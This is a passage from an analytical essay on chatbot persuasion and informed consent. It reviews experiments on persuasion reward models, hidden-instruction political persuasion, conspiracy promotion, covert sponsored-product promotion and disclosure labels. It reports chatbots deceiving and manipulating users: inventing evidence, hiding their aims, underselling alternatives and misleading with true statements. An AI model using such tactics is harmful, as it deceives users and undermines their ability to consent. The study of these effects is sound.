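A company could accurately describe how its chatbot treats 98% of users and still leave the other 2% uninformed about how it will treat them. It could warn that the chatbot sometimes encourages harmful choices in people who depend on it, but dependent users may not recognise themselves in that description. If the chatbot sorted users by something like their favourite colour, nobody could tell from the warning which group they were in. Turning off the chatbot's memory wouldn't count as refusing, because the model could sort users without any stored notes. Users could refuse if they were able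 to choose a version that wasn't trained on user ratings.

The majority cannot accept the influence on everyone's behalf either, since they have experienced only the good advice. The gameable users wanted approval, and the pharmacist came close to asking for it. But she asked a chatbot that presented itself as a therapist, and she could not have known that it would have given a more independent-minded patient the opposite advice.

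## Models trained to change political opinions

Chai, Meta and OpenAI rewarded their chatbots for messages, hearts or ratings, and any change in what users believed was a by-product. A developer can also reward a chatbot directly for changing beliefs, as Wei and colleagues did with their simulated jurors. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this with real people. They built a reward model that predicts how far a conversation will shift someone's political opinion, and used it to pick a chatbot's replies.

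In three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, researchers tested how well 19 language models could change people's agreement with 707 political positions, on subjects such as housing, immigration and public sector pay. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked to a model for two to ten turns, and rated the position again. The persuasive effect averaged 9.4 points, measured as the difference in average final agreement between these participants and a control group who had no persuasive conversation. In a follow-up to the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

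### The persuasion reward model

The reward model learned from 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade people whose opinions the researchers had measured before and after. It predicted how much a person's opinion would change, based on the conversation so far. In new conversations, the researchers used these predictions to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, using best-of-N selection as Chai did.

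All the chatbots were instructed to persuade, whether or not a reward model chose their replies. The total effect therefore includes the influence of both instructions and training, and the reward model's contribution is what it added to the effect of the instructions. On two of Meta's Llama models, it added 2.32 points to an effect of 7.3. On commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, it added 0.63 points on average, and nothing in one of the two experiments.

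Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less variation to select from. If the candidates' scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 is on average about 1.6 standard deviations (a measure of their spread) above the mean, so halving the spread halves the gain from selection.

The researchers also fine-tuned the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations so that the models would imitate what had worked. This added 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from chance. This may be because a model trained this way copies everything in a successful conversation, including the parts that had nothing to do with its success.

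The table compares these methods with the other things the researchers varied. The right-hand column comes from the version Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science*.

| What the researchers changed | Added persuasion (points) | Effect without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Llama models | +2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward model, commercial models | +0.63 | 9.8 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, Llama models | +0.26 (not significant) | – |
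| Instruction to give facts and evidence | +2.29 | 8.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in pre-training (estimate) | +1.59 | 10.6 |
| Information about the user | +0.43 | 8.5 |

Personalisation had a small effect. Some versions gave the model a participant's age, gender, party, existing opinion and reasons for holding it, but no version added more than one point.

According to the paper's abstract, post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%. Both figures are relative gains in the best cases. The 27% is the increase from 8.34 points under a bare instruction to be persuasive to 10.60 under the instruction to give facts. The main text doesn't show the calculation behind the 51%, but the figure fits the smaller Llama model, whose effect rose from about 6 points to about 9 with the reward model. That made a model small enough to run on a laptop about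 as persuasive as the GPT-4o of August 2024. The gain is about 32% averaged over both Llama models and about 6% for commercial models.

A routine update made a bigger difference than any of these methods. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. The March version is probably the one OpenAI restored after withdrawing its sycophantic April update. OpenAI hasn't published enough about its post-training for outsiders to tell what made the difference. Both versions had instructions to persuade, so the result doesn't show that the newer one tried to persuade people in ordinary use. Still, people who had used GPT-4o since the previous summer now had a more persuasive chatbot under the same name.

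### Why more claims persuade

The instruction to give facts and evidence was more persuasive than instructions to tell stories, appeal to the user's moral values, or ask about their views before arguing. To find out why, the researchers used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations, and compared a sample of its counts with professional fact-checkers' counts. Instructions that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. When instructed to give facts, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. The researchers estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions they tested.

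The number of claims explains less of the reward model's effect. Selection by the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation on the Llama models. At 0.3 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. This calculation is rough, because the rate comes from comparing instructions and may not apply to selection, but it suggests that the reward model also selected for something else, perhaps better-chosen claims or a more effective tone.

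### The cost in accuracy

A second model with web search checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them as more accurate than inaccurate. This share fell when persuasion rose. The reward model lowered it by 2.2 percentage points on the Llama models. For the March version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% under the instruction to give facts and 78% under other instructions. That version's claims were also 12.5 points less accurate than those of the earlier August version. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points but did not make the models more persuasive.

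Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the persuasive effect of combining the best model, instructions, personalisation and training. Together, these shifted opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed with the position. These conversations contained about 22 claims each, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were also no more persuasive. A model that has to make more factual claims probably runs short of true ones. If so, a developer could require accuracy and lose little persuasive power, at least on questions where each side has many true points to make.

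Conspiracy theories are a harder case because there is usually little good evidence for them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. Standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when told to promote the theory, and lowered it by 12.9 when told to debunk it. Participants rated the promoting chatbot's arguments higher than the debunking chatbot's and considered it no more biased.

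The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its false claims in favour of conspiracy theories fell from 22.8% of the total to 5.9%, and its effect on belief fell to 4.6 points. Debunking still lowered belief by 11 points. Part of the drop in persuasive effect came from the 15% of conversations in which the chatbot failed to argue for the theory, often because it began by setting out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect, partly by leaving out context or by placing true statements side by side so that they suggested something false. A rule against false statements therefore only partly protects users.

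Newer models differed widely in whether they would promote a conspiracy theory. When told they could invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. The models were all instructed to influence belief, but training determines which instructions a model will follow.

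### Comparison with expert persuaders

Effects of ten points are easier to interpret when compared with what skilled people can achieve. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The strongest human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

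Ordinary crowd workers shifted opinions by 4.7 points and the debaters by 8.3, but the AI models beat the debaters by 4.6 points. Forty-three of the debaters then received about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, still 4.1 points behind the AI. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm shifted opinions by 6.9 points. In a separate test, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7p and talking to the AI raised it by about 21p.

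Speed and volume seem to explain most of the AI's lead. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. None of these models used a persuasion reward model. The researchers instructed them to give information, which had worked best in the 2025 experiments.

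Participants were poor judges of what they heard. How strongly they felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). The researchers did not even tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI.

Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The difference in donations had also disappeared after four and a half months.

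### Eight weeks of covert argument

Researchers paid the participants in all these experiments to discuss politics. The best evidence against using the results to predict what happens in everyday use comes from a field experiment in which people used a chatbot for their own purposes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot with web search, voice and other features of commercial products. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

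The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of the participants into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, as "a natural continuation, not a lecture". The other two groups used the same chatbot without the instruction. At the end of the eight weeks, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a second chatbot that openly argued against their view.

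Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. To make these figures easier to interpret, the researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in a referendum. The covert argument would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, with a margin of error from 1.6 points in the opposite direction to 3.7 points in the intended direction. The open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

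The chatbot influenced people in this experiment because an extra paragraph in its system prompt instructed it to. Neither of its underlying models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, was rewarded in training for changing participants' minds.

### How much exposure explains

Most conversations gave the chatbot no opening to mention basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even with the researchers' help. After five weeks, the instruction had reached only a third of the group, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page. Subjects such as abortion and immigration came up less often than money and work, so a chatbot would have had even fewer chances to raise them.

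Among people who completed the final survey, the instruction raised the share who encountered at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only this additional half of the group, its effect on them was about twice the average effect, at 0.068 standard deviations. This is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so failing to reach people explains only part of the gap.

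The arguments that did reach people were also brief. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Their effect may also have worn off before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the previous 24 hours, the average effect was 0.099, though these people chose what to talk about and may differ from the rest. However, people whose earlier conversations offered the most openings were no more persuaded than those with the fewest, even though they met more than twice as many arguments.

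An earlier test on the same chatbot suggests that secrecy didn't make the argument weak. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions either to praise social media's effect on mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, an effect that was still detectable after three weeks but gone after nine. Covert argument can therefore change opinions when the subject comes up and the conversation stays on it.

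### What the field experiment can't exclude

The experiment doesn't show what a model trained to persuade would do in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues note that post-training can make a model more persuasive than instructions alone. A reward model like the one in the 2025 experiments would also choose among candidate replies at every turn, instead of occasionally adding two sentences. The trained model would still be limited by the shortage of conversations in which a political opinion was at stake. But a company could train for a general slant instead of a single policy, which would give the chatbot more opportunities to persuade. Velez and colleagues reply that a broad slant would also be easier for auditors to detect.

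Participants had talked to the chatbot for only a month before the covert argument began, whereas some people have talked to a companion for years. The researchers cancelled a planned follow-up because the initial effect was so small, and therefore don't know how long it lasted. In other ways, the study probably made persuasion easier than it would normally be, because few Americans have firm views on basic income and the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

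Some participants noticed the persuasion. On average, those whose chatbot had the hidden instruction rated it as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they had trusted it and used it about as much as everyone else. A company that told its chatbot to argue for something and also trained it on users' ratings might unintentionally teach it to hide the persuasion better, because the ratings could favour subtler arguments. The researchers took 437 messages to which the chatbot had replied with a covert argument, and generated an openly persuasive reply to each. A publicly available reward model, trained to predict which replies people prefer, scored the covert reply higher in 67% of pairs.

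### What participants had agreed to

Participants in Velez and colleagues' study consented at the start of the first survey. The researchers told them how long the study would last, what it paid, how to begin, and that they might encounter persuasive information. They did not tell participants the subject, which side the chatbot would argue, or that it had a hidden instruction. Asking the chatbot might not have helped, because the default model, DeepSeek V3.2, did not reveal its instructions when asked in the researchers' tests. Participants could stop using the chatbot, but they would lose the weekly payment.

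This is a limited form of intent disclosure. It warned people about persuasion in general, but they could reasonably have expected the persuasion to come from news articles or survey questions rather than from the assistant helping them plan a holiday. It also did not qualify as authorised deception, because it gave no sign that the researchers were hiding anything. The paper describes no debriefing.

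The other experiments show that researchers can do more. In the 2025 experiments, researchers told participants in the consent form that they might talk to an AI model, and debriefed everyone at the end. Costello and colleagues told the misled participants what the chatbot had done, then had another chatbot rebut its false claims. Such a correction can undo much of the harm, although it doesn't replace consent. In their first experiment, belief in the conspiracy theory fell to 5.8 points below its starting level.

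### Accepting reasons that may be false

People can agree in advance to hear a one-sided argument, as customers do with a salesperson. Nora does this if she asks a chatbot for the best case against her view on rent control, though the argument may still change her mind. Participants in the open conversation about basic income easily recognised that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, but it still shifted their opinions. That shift isn't objectionable if the chatbot persuaded them with good reasons.

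Whether she can also accept false claims depends partly on why they are false. Everyone who relies on newspapers, doctors or friends accepts some honest mistakes. A company could measure how often its chatbot is wrong when it argues for a position, and tell her the rate. If she then goes ahead, she has accepted that risk, much as Miguel accepted that an experimental injection might have unknown side effects.

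Suppose instead that the company selects replies for how well they change minds, and knows that this makes false claims more common. A notice that chatbots can make mistakes would be true but would leave out something Nora would want to know. Her agreement would be no more valid than Miguel's was when his doctor didn't tell him about a known risk.

Suppose the company also tells Nora this, and she still wants the conversation as practice for a debate. She can waive her right not to be deceived, as poker players do. But unlike a poker player, who knows that any bet may be a bluff, she hopes to learn from the true claims and can't tell which they are. Nor can she look up all 37 claims made in a quarter of an hour. Because she can't properly check the reasons and reject the bad ones, she has agreed to some deception along with the persuasion. She can limit the damage by keeping to one subject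 and asking for a list of corrections at the end. The participants in the field experiment couldn't take that precaution, because nobody had told them which of their opinions the chatbot was arguing against.

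## Two experiments that told users about the influence

Telling people that a chatbot is trying to influence them lets them discount what it says or refuse the conversation. Two teams of researchers tested this in 2026. In a shopping experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels made little difference to what people chose. In a political experiment, showing people the chatbot's instructions halved its effect on their opinions. In both experiments, the influence came from instructions given to the chatbot.

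### A chatbot that promoted certain books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 e-book readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose, though the researchers later paid them its price instead. The researchers picked one book in five at random to be "sponsored", so the sponsored books were no better or worse on average than the others, and someone choosing blindly would pick one 20% of the time.

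Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. One group's chatbot showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. Another group's chatbot was instructed to promote sponsored books aggressively and never admit doing so.

Two weeks later, the researchers ran a second study with two more groups. They warned one group that the chatbot would promote some products, and labeled each promoted book "Sponsored". The other group got no warning, and its chatbot had instructions to promote the books without arousing suspicion.

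| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Kept the book instead of taking $1, before and after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% → 31.8% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% → 27.0% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% → 32.4% |
| Persuading chatbot, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.8% → 33.8% |
| Subtly persuading chatbot | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% → 33.0% |

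Replacing the search page with a chatbot did not by itself significantly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but instructing the chatbot to persuade more than doubled it. This share was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels. The drop was not statistically significant, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 4, so the warning may still have had an effect. The two groups also took part in separate studies, so they may have differed in other ways.

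Hiding the persuasion reduced the chatbot's effect much more than disclosing it did. The subtle chatbot sold fewer sponsored books than the labelled one, a significant difference of 14.8 points. A company that cared only about sales would therefore have no reason to avoid the labels.

### Why the labels did so little

The labels marked the books the chatbot was promoting, but the chatbot also influenced people through its descriptions of the other books. Salvi and colleagues used three language models to identify the tactics in each description. The persuading chatbot described almost every sponsored book in glowing terms and often linked it to the user's tastes. It was 55 percentage points more likely to add caveats or warnings to an unsponsored book, and 42 points more likely to give it a flat, minimal description.

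Users were most likely to choose a sponsored option when the chatbot undersold the alternatives. The researchers didn't vary the tactics, so they can't be sure that underselling caused those choices. But if it did, a "Sponsored" label would give users little protection. Suppose Nora asks for a wartime novel and sees five books, one labelled. She may discount the praise for that book, but she has no warning that the chatbot has made the other four sound dull. In some of the labelled conversations, the chatbot presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

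After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations and, if so, towards which books. Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The average was 17.9% for the persuading chatbot, 9.5% for the subtle one and 35.1% with the warning and labels. Most people who noticed the bias could identify the sponsored books, so the scores were low mainly because few noticed it.

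The score for the labelled version doesn't measure how many people saw the labels. Someone who read every label might still answer that the recommendations weren't biased, because a shop that openly advertises certain products may not seem biased to them. The researchers didn't ask participants whether they remembered the labels or the warning.

People also overlook hidden aims in more personal decisions. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical problems about money or relationships and had them discuss the options with a chatbot. In the relationship problems, people moved towards a harmful option in 42.3% of cases when the chatbot had a hidden aim, compared with 12.8% when it was neutral. Only 8.1% of those given the chatbot with a hidden aim mentioned noticing an ulterior motive, though the researchers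 hadn't asked about one directly. Most participants found the manipulative chatbot helpful.

### What keeping the book does and doesn't show

Participants in the shopping experiment could keep their book or swap it for a dollar. About a third kept it. The researchers then explained the purpose of the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and let everyone choose again. In each of the three groups with a persuading chatbot, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points.

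The fall was only five points partly because most participants had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. Of the roughly 460 people in these groups who first kept their book, 73, or about one in six, switched to the dollar after the debriefing. In the search group, 10 of about 133 did. These figures include people who had chosen an unsponsored book and so had less reason to reconsider. If the whole fall in the labelled group came from people who had chosen a sponsored book, the fall among them would be about 9 points.

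Salvi and colleagues argue that the chatbot created genuine conviction, because people it had persuaded kept their books at least as often as everyone else, and most still kept them after learning the truth. This is good evidence that the chatbot didn't leave people with books they disliked. But the catalogue came from readers' lists of the decade's best books, and the average price was $7.40, so a book could easily be worth more than a dollar to someone who would have preferred another one.

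Keeping the book also doesn't mean accepting how the chatbot sold it. Nora might look forward to reading her novel and still object that the chatbot made the alternatives sound dull. Giving up the book doesn't prove that someone objected, either. The share who kept their book fell by 3.2 points even with the neutral chatbot, which had put sponsored books first but hadn't argued for them, so some people may have been reacting to the debriefing.

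A better test of people's choice of book would let them choose again from the same books with neutral descriptions. Participants who received the warning could choose an unsponsored book without penalty, but they couldn't switch to a neutral chatbot. To test whether people accept the influence, researchers would have to offer them a neutral chatbot and a persuading one beforehand, and explain what each does.

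After the full debriefing, the share of participants who kept their book fell as much in the warned group as in the groups that had received no warning. This suggests that the warning had left out something that mattered to them. The warned participants knew that the chatbot would promote some products, but not that it had instructions to use whatever tactics worked. By Millum and Bromwich's test of shared understanding, they had agreed at most to product promotion.

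All participants had also told Prolific, the company that recruited them, that they were willing to join studies involving deception. This resembles authorised deception, but in a very general form. The persuading chatbot's instructions cited this agreement as a reason to keep its aim secret.

### A political chatbot that came with its instructions

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a more detailed disclosure. The researchers asked 1,500 UK adults to rate a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it with a chatbot for two to six turns, and rate it again. The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-5.6 and argued for the policy. It was instructed to give facts and evidence, the instruction that had worked best in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments. The researchers chose 60 policies on which people had been relatively easy to persuade in those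 experiments.

All participants used the same chatbot, and only the information they received about it varied. One group received none. Another saw a card with an EU badge for AI-generated content and a statement that they would be talking to an AI chatbot, not a person. A banner repeated the statement during the conversation. EU law has required this kind of identity disclosure from chatbots since August 2026.

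The remaining participants received intent disclosure as well. Their card stated that the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion" and named the position it would argue for. The card also explained that the chatbot would use facts, evidence and expert opinions and had instructions not to reveal its aim, and quoted part of those instructions. Participants had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds, and a banner during the chat reminded them of the chatbot's purpose.

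| | No disclosure | Identity disclosure | Identity and intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the policy (out of 100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Agreed that the chatbot tried to manipulate them (1–7) | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Found the campaign's methods acceptable (1–7) | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Were aware of the attempt to persuade them (1–7) | 4.6 | 4.5 | 5.2 |

The seven-point ratings in the table are estimates for someone who began with a neutral view of the policy.

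Identity disclosure made almost no difference, and the experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than about two points in either direction. Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, but it gave them no new information, because 98% of the group without a label also knew they had talked to an AI. Nearly 30% of that group remembered seeing a label that wasn't there.

Intent disclosure cut the shift in opinion roughly in half, and its estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies. It also made people more likely to feel manipulated, to find the campaign's methods unacceptable and to support penalties for the campaign, but these changes were modest. Even people who had read that the chatbot would conceal its aim tended to disagree that it had tried to manipulate them, and on average they rated the campaign's methods slightly above the midpoint for acceptability.

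People asked about such campaigns in advance were less tolerant. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name a political issue that mattered to them. Participants then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to talk. On average, they rated its acceptability at about 3.6 out of 7 in both countries. Aiming to persuade rather than inform and using a chatbot rather than a person each lowered the rating by about half a point.

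The two sets of ratings aren't directly comparable. People judging a campaign in advance were considering issues they cared deeply about, while participants in the chatbot experiment rated the importance of their assigned policy at only about 43 out of 100. The pleasant, informative conversation may also have made participants more tolerant, in which case their ratings are weaker evidence of what they would have agreed to beforehand.

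### Persuasion knowledge theory

Friestad and Wright proposed a theory in 1994 that helps explain why intent disclosure worked. Over the years, people learn how others try to persuade them, for example that salespeople flatter customers and that advertisements leave out drawbacks. Friestad and Wright called this persuasion knowledge. It helps only when people recognise that someone is trying to persuade them, and then it can change how they interpret what they hear. A friendly question may seem like a sales technique, and a striking statistic may seem picked to support the speaker's side.

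People who recognise persuasion may discount the message, argue against it, leave the conversation or decide that the speaker has a fair point. According to the theory, a disclosure should have an effect when it reveals an intention that people hadn't recognised, but not when it repeats what they already know. This fits the political experiment, where almost everyone knew that the chatbot was an AI, but not everyone realised how deliberately it was trying to change their opinion.

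Participants who received intent disclosure were more aware of the persuasion and more likely to argue against the chatbot in their heads. In their messages, 15.5% openly disagreed with it at least once, compared with 7.1% of those who received no disclosure. They didn't become significantly angrier. These results suggest that they examined the arguments more critically rather than just becoming annoyed. But the researchers measured these reactions after the change in opinion, so they can't show that the reactions caused the smaller shift.

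A related theory, reactance, holds that people resist persuasion when they feel it threatens their freedom to think as they like. They may then reject a good argument because of who is making it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's survey found signs of reactance, since people saw campaigns that openly aimed to persuade them as a greater threat to their freedom. Disclosure may therefore help people judge arguments better, or it may just make them harder to persuade of anything.

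People can also rate a persuader as less persuasive without becoming harder to persuade. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people in virtual-reality headsets debate a chatbot that sometimes received data on their heart rate and pupil size. Halfway through, the researchers told participants about the data. Participants then rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but how far their opinions moved towards its position did not clearly change. The study was small, and the disclosure always came at the same point, so tiredness or practice could also explain the lower ratings.

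### Why one disclosure worked better

The results of the shopping and political experiments may differ less than they appear to. In the shopping experiment, instructions to persuade raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points over the neutral chatbot, and the warning and labels removed about 17% of that increase. In the political experiment, intent disclosure removed about half of the shift in opinion. But given the margins of error, the warning and labels could have removed as much as 44% of the increase, and intent disclosure as little as 35% of the shift.

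If the difference is real, one likely reason is that the political experiment told participants more. Shoppers learned which books the chatbot would promote, but not how hard it would push or what methods it would use. A "Sponsored" label reveals a commercial interest, which is more than identity disclosure does but much less than full intent disclosure. Participants in the political experiment read the chatbot's aim, method and instructions. The researchers tested these disclosures together, so they can't tell which mattered most. The reminder on the banner might have been enough, or the instruction to conceal the aim might have made people suspicious.

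Participants in the political experiment could also argue back more easily, because they could draw on their own opinions, experience and memories of the news when discussing public spending. Participants in the shopping experiment were choosing between five unfamiliar novels. They had little to go on except the descriptions, and the researchers had asked them not to look the books up online. Even a suspicious shopper could hardly tell whether a caveat about an unsponsored book was fair.

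Resisting was also easier in the political experiment, because participants could give the same rating as before. Shoppers had to choose a book, and to avoid the promoted one they had to pick from books the chatbot had described less favourably. They also had little reason to resist, because the book was free, most titles in the catalogue were well liked, and following a biased recommendation would probably leave them with, at worst, a slightly less suitable novel. People might take a warning more seriously when buying a pension or choosing medical treatment, but neither experiment tested such a high-stakes decision.

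The content of the disclosure is probably an important part of the explanation, because the full debriefing led warned shoppers to give up their books as often as unwarned ones. Researchers could test this by repeating the shopping experiment and showing people the chatbot's instructions, including the order to make sponsored books sound more attractive than the others. If people still chose the sponsored books as often, the task or the low stakes would be a better explanation.

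The political experiment's method would be hard to apply to trained influence, because a chatbot's instructions don't show what it learned in training. A company would have to disclose test results instead, for example that the chatbot praised weak business plans in 40% of tests. Neither team tested whether a statement like this would help users as much as showing them a direct instruction to the chatbot to change their opinion.

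Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that intent disclosure may become less effective as people get used to it, and that a company could lie about its chatbot's purpose. Their participants saw the card once, in a study they were paid to complete. Someone who saw the same card before every conversation might soon stop reading it.

### What the remaining 6.3 points could be

Participants who received intent disclosure still moved 6.3 points towards the chatbot's position. Some of them may not have taken in the disclosure, since only 79.1% remembered it afterwards. Suppose the disclosure had no effect on the other 20.9%, and they moved 13 points, like the people who saw only the AI label. They would account for about 2.7 of the 6.3 points, and those who remembered the disclosure would have moved about 4.5 points on average, so the influence still worked on people who knew about it.

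Part of this could be an effect of the survey. All three groups talked to the persuading chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how much ratings would have changed after a neutral conversation. Some participants may also have raised their ratings because they thought the researchers expected it. This doesn't affect the comparison between the groups, but it makes the 6.3 points harder to interpret.

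Good arguments could explain much of the rest. An automated fact-checking method rated 95.7% of the chatbot's 12,681 factual claims as more accurate than not. A participant who learns something relevant about a policy has a good reason to reconsider it, even if she knows the chatbot is meant to persuade her. If this explains the remaining shift, it is ordinary persuasion. But a chatbot can mislead people with true statements by leaving out the other side, as Costello and colleagues found when they restricted a chatbot to accurate claims. Participants who knew its case was one-sided could allow for this, though they may not have known what was missing.

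Participants may also have tried to resist the chatbot's arguments and failed. Those who received the disclosure argued back more, but they had only a few minutes to answer a fluent chatbot that could produce new evidence at every turn. Someone may suspect that an argument is flawed, fail to find the flaw, and end up partly convinced. To test whether this happened or the arguments were good, researchers could give people time to check the claims and read the best case for the other side. If their opinions then returned to where they started, the conversation would probably have moved them further than the evidence justified.

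The half of the shift that disclosure removed is just as hard to interpret. People may have stopped giving the chatbot's arguments too much weight, or they may have started giving good arguments too little, so halving the effect isn't a benefit in itself. For example, a public health agency that openly used a chatbot to explain vaccines would have reason to worry if disclosure made people dismiss accurate information.

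The experiment can't show that anyone accepted the influence either, even though intent disclosure gave participants most of the information they needed. Participants had to complete two rounds of conversation before they could continue with the survey, and the researchers never asked whether they agreed to be persuaded. They could stop after that, but the group that received intent disclosure wrote slightly more messages than the group that received none. Some may have wanted to hear more, and others may have stayed to argue.

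Researchers could measure acceptance more directly by paying participants the same amount if they skip the conversation or choose a neutral chatbot. A person who understood the disclosure and still chose the persuading chatbot would have accepted an attempt to change her mind, even if she hadn't agreed in advance with the opinion she ended up holding. Whether her approval afterwards could also justify the influence is a separate question.

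### How ChatGPT discloses its ads

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By August it had expanded them to countries including the United Kingdom, Brazil and Japan, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Adults may see ads on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost paid plan.

The ads appear separately from ChatGPT's replies, usually below them. Each ad includes the advertiser's name, logo, headline and description, according to *Ads in ChatGPT the basics*, OpenAI's page for advertisers. In *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for users, OpenAI promises that ads are clearly labelled and don't influence replies. It says that separate systems handle the ads and the replies, and that advertisers can't change what ChatGPT writes. OpenAI doesn't place ads near conversations about health or politics, and doesn't accept political advertising.

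This arrangement is much closer to the search page or neutral chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' experiment than to the persuading chatbot. A labelled ad below a reply is separate from the advice, so users can ignore it without deciding which parts of the reply to trust. The experiment suggests that placing a product prominently influences users far less than having the chatbot argue for it. If OpenAI keeps its promise, we can infer little about ChatGPT's current ads from the poor performance of "Sponsored" labels in the experiment. But the same kind of label would be much less useful if a chatbot's replies promoted products.

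OpenAI also tells users some of the factors it uses to choose ads: the current conversation, the ad's content, the advertiser's bid and, if personalisation is on, information such as past chats and ChatGPT's memory of the user. Users can ask why they are seeing a particular ad, hide it, or turn off personalisation. Turning it off doesn't stop the ads, which still depend on the current conversation.

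People on the free plan can refuse ads, but they then get fewer messages and may lose tools such as image generation. They can also avoid ads by paying for a more expensive plan. Go subscribers can get the reduced ad-free option only by returning to the free plan. Users who have refused ads may see a banner with an option to turn ads back on when they reach their message limit.

For ads, this comes closer to acceptance than either experiment did. A user can learn that the ads exist, refuse them and later change her mind. If she refuses, she gets lower limits, which aren't obviously a penalty because the ads help to pay for the service. The limits matter more, though, to someone who depends on the tools she would lose.

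In March, OpenAI reported that users rarely dismissed ads and that its measures of trust hadn't changed. These results are weak evidence that people accept the ads. A user may leave an ad on the screen because she finds it useful, hasn't noticed it, or finds it easier to scroll past than to dismiss.

Users who agree to ads also haven't agreed to every influence in the replies above them. Suppose Nora pastes in her business plan, and ChatGPT praises it too warmly above an ad for accounting software. The ad is clearly labelled, and the advertiser didn't cause the praise, but the praise could make her more willing to spend money on the business. The ad controls let her ask why she saw the ad, but not whether training on users' ratings made the reply more flattering.

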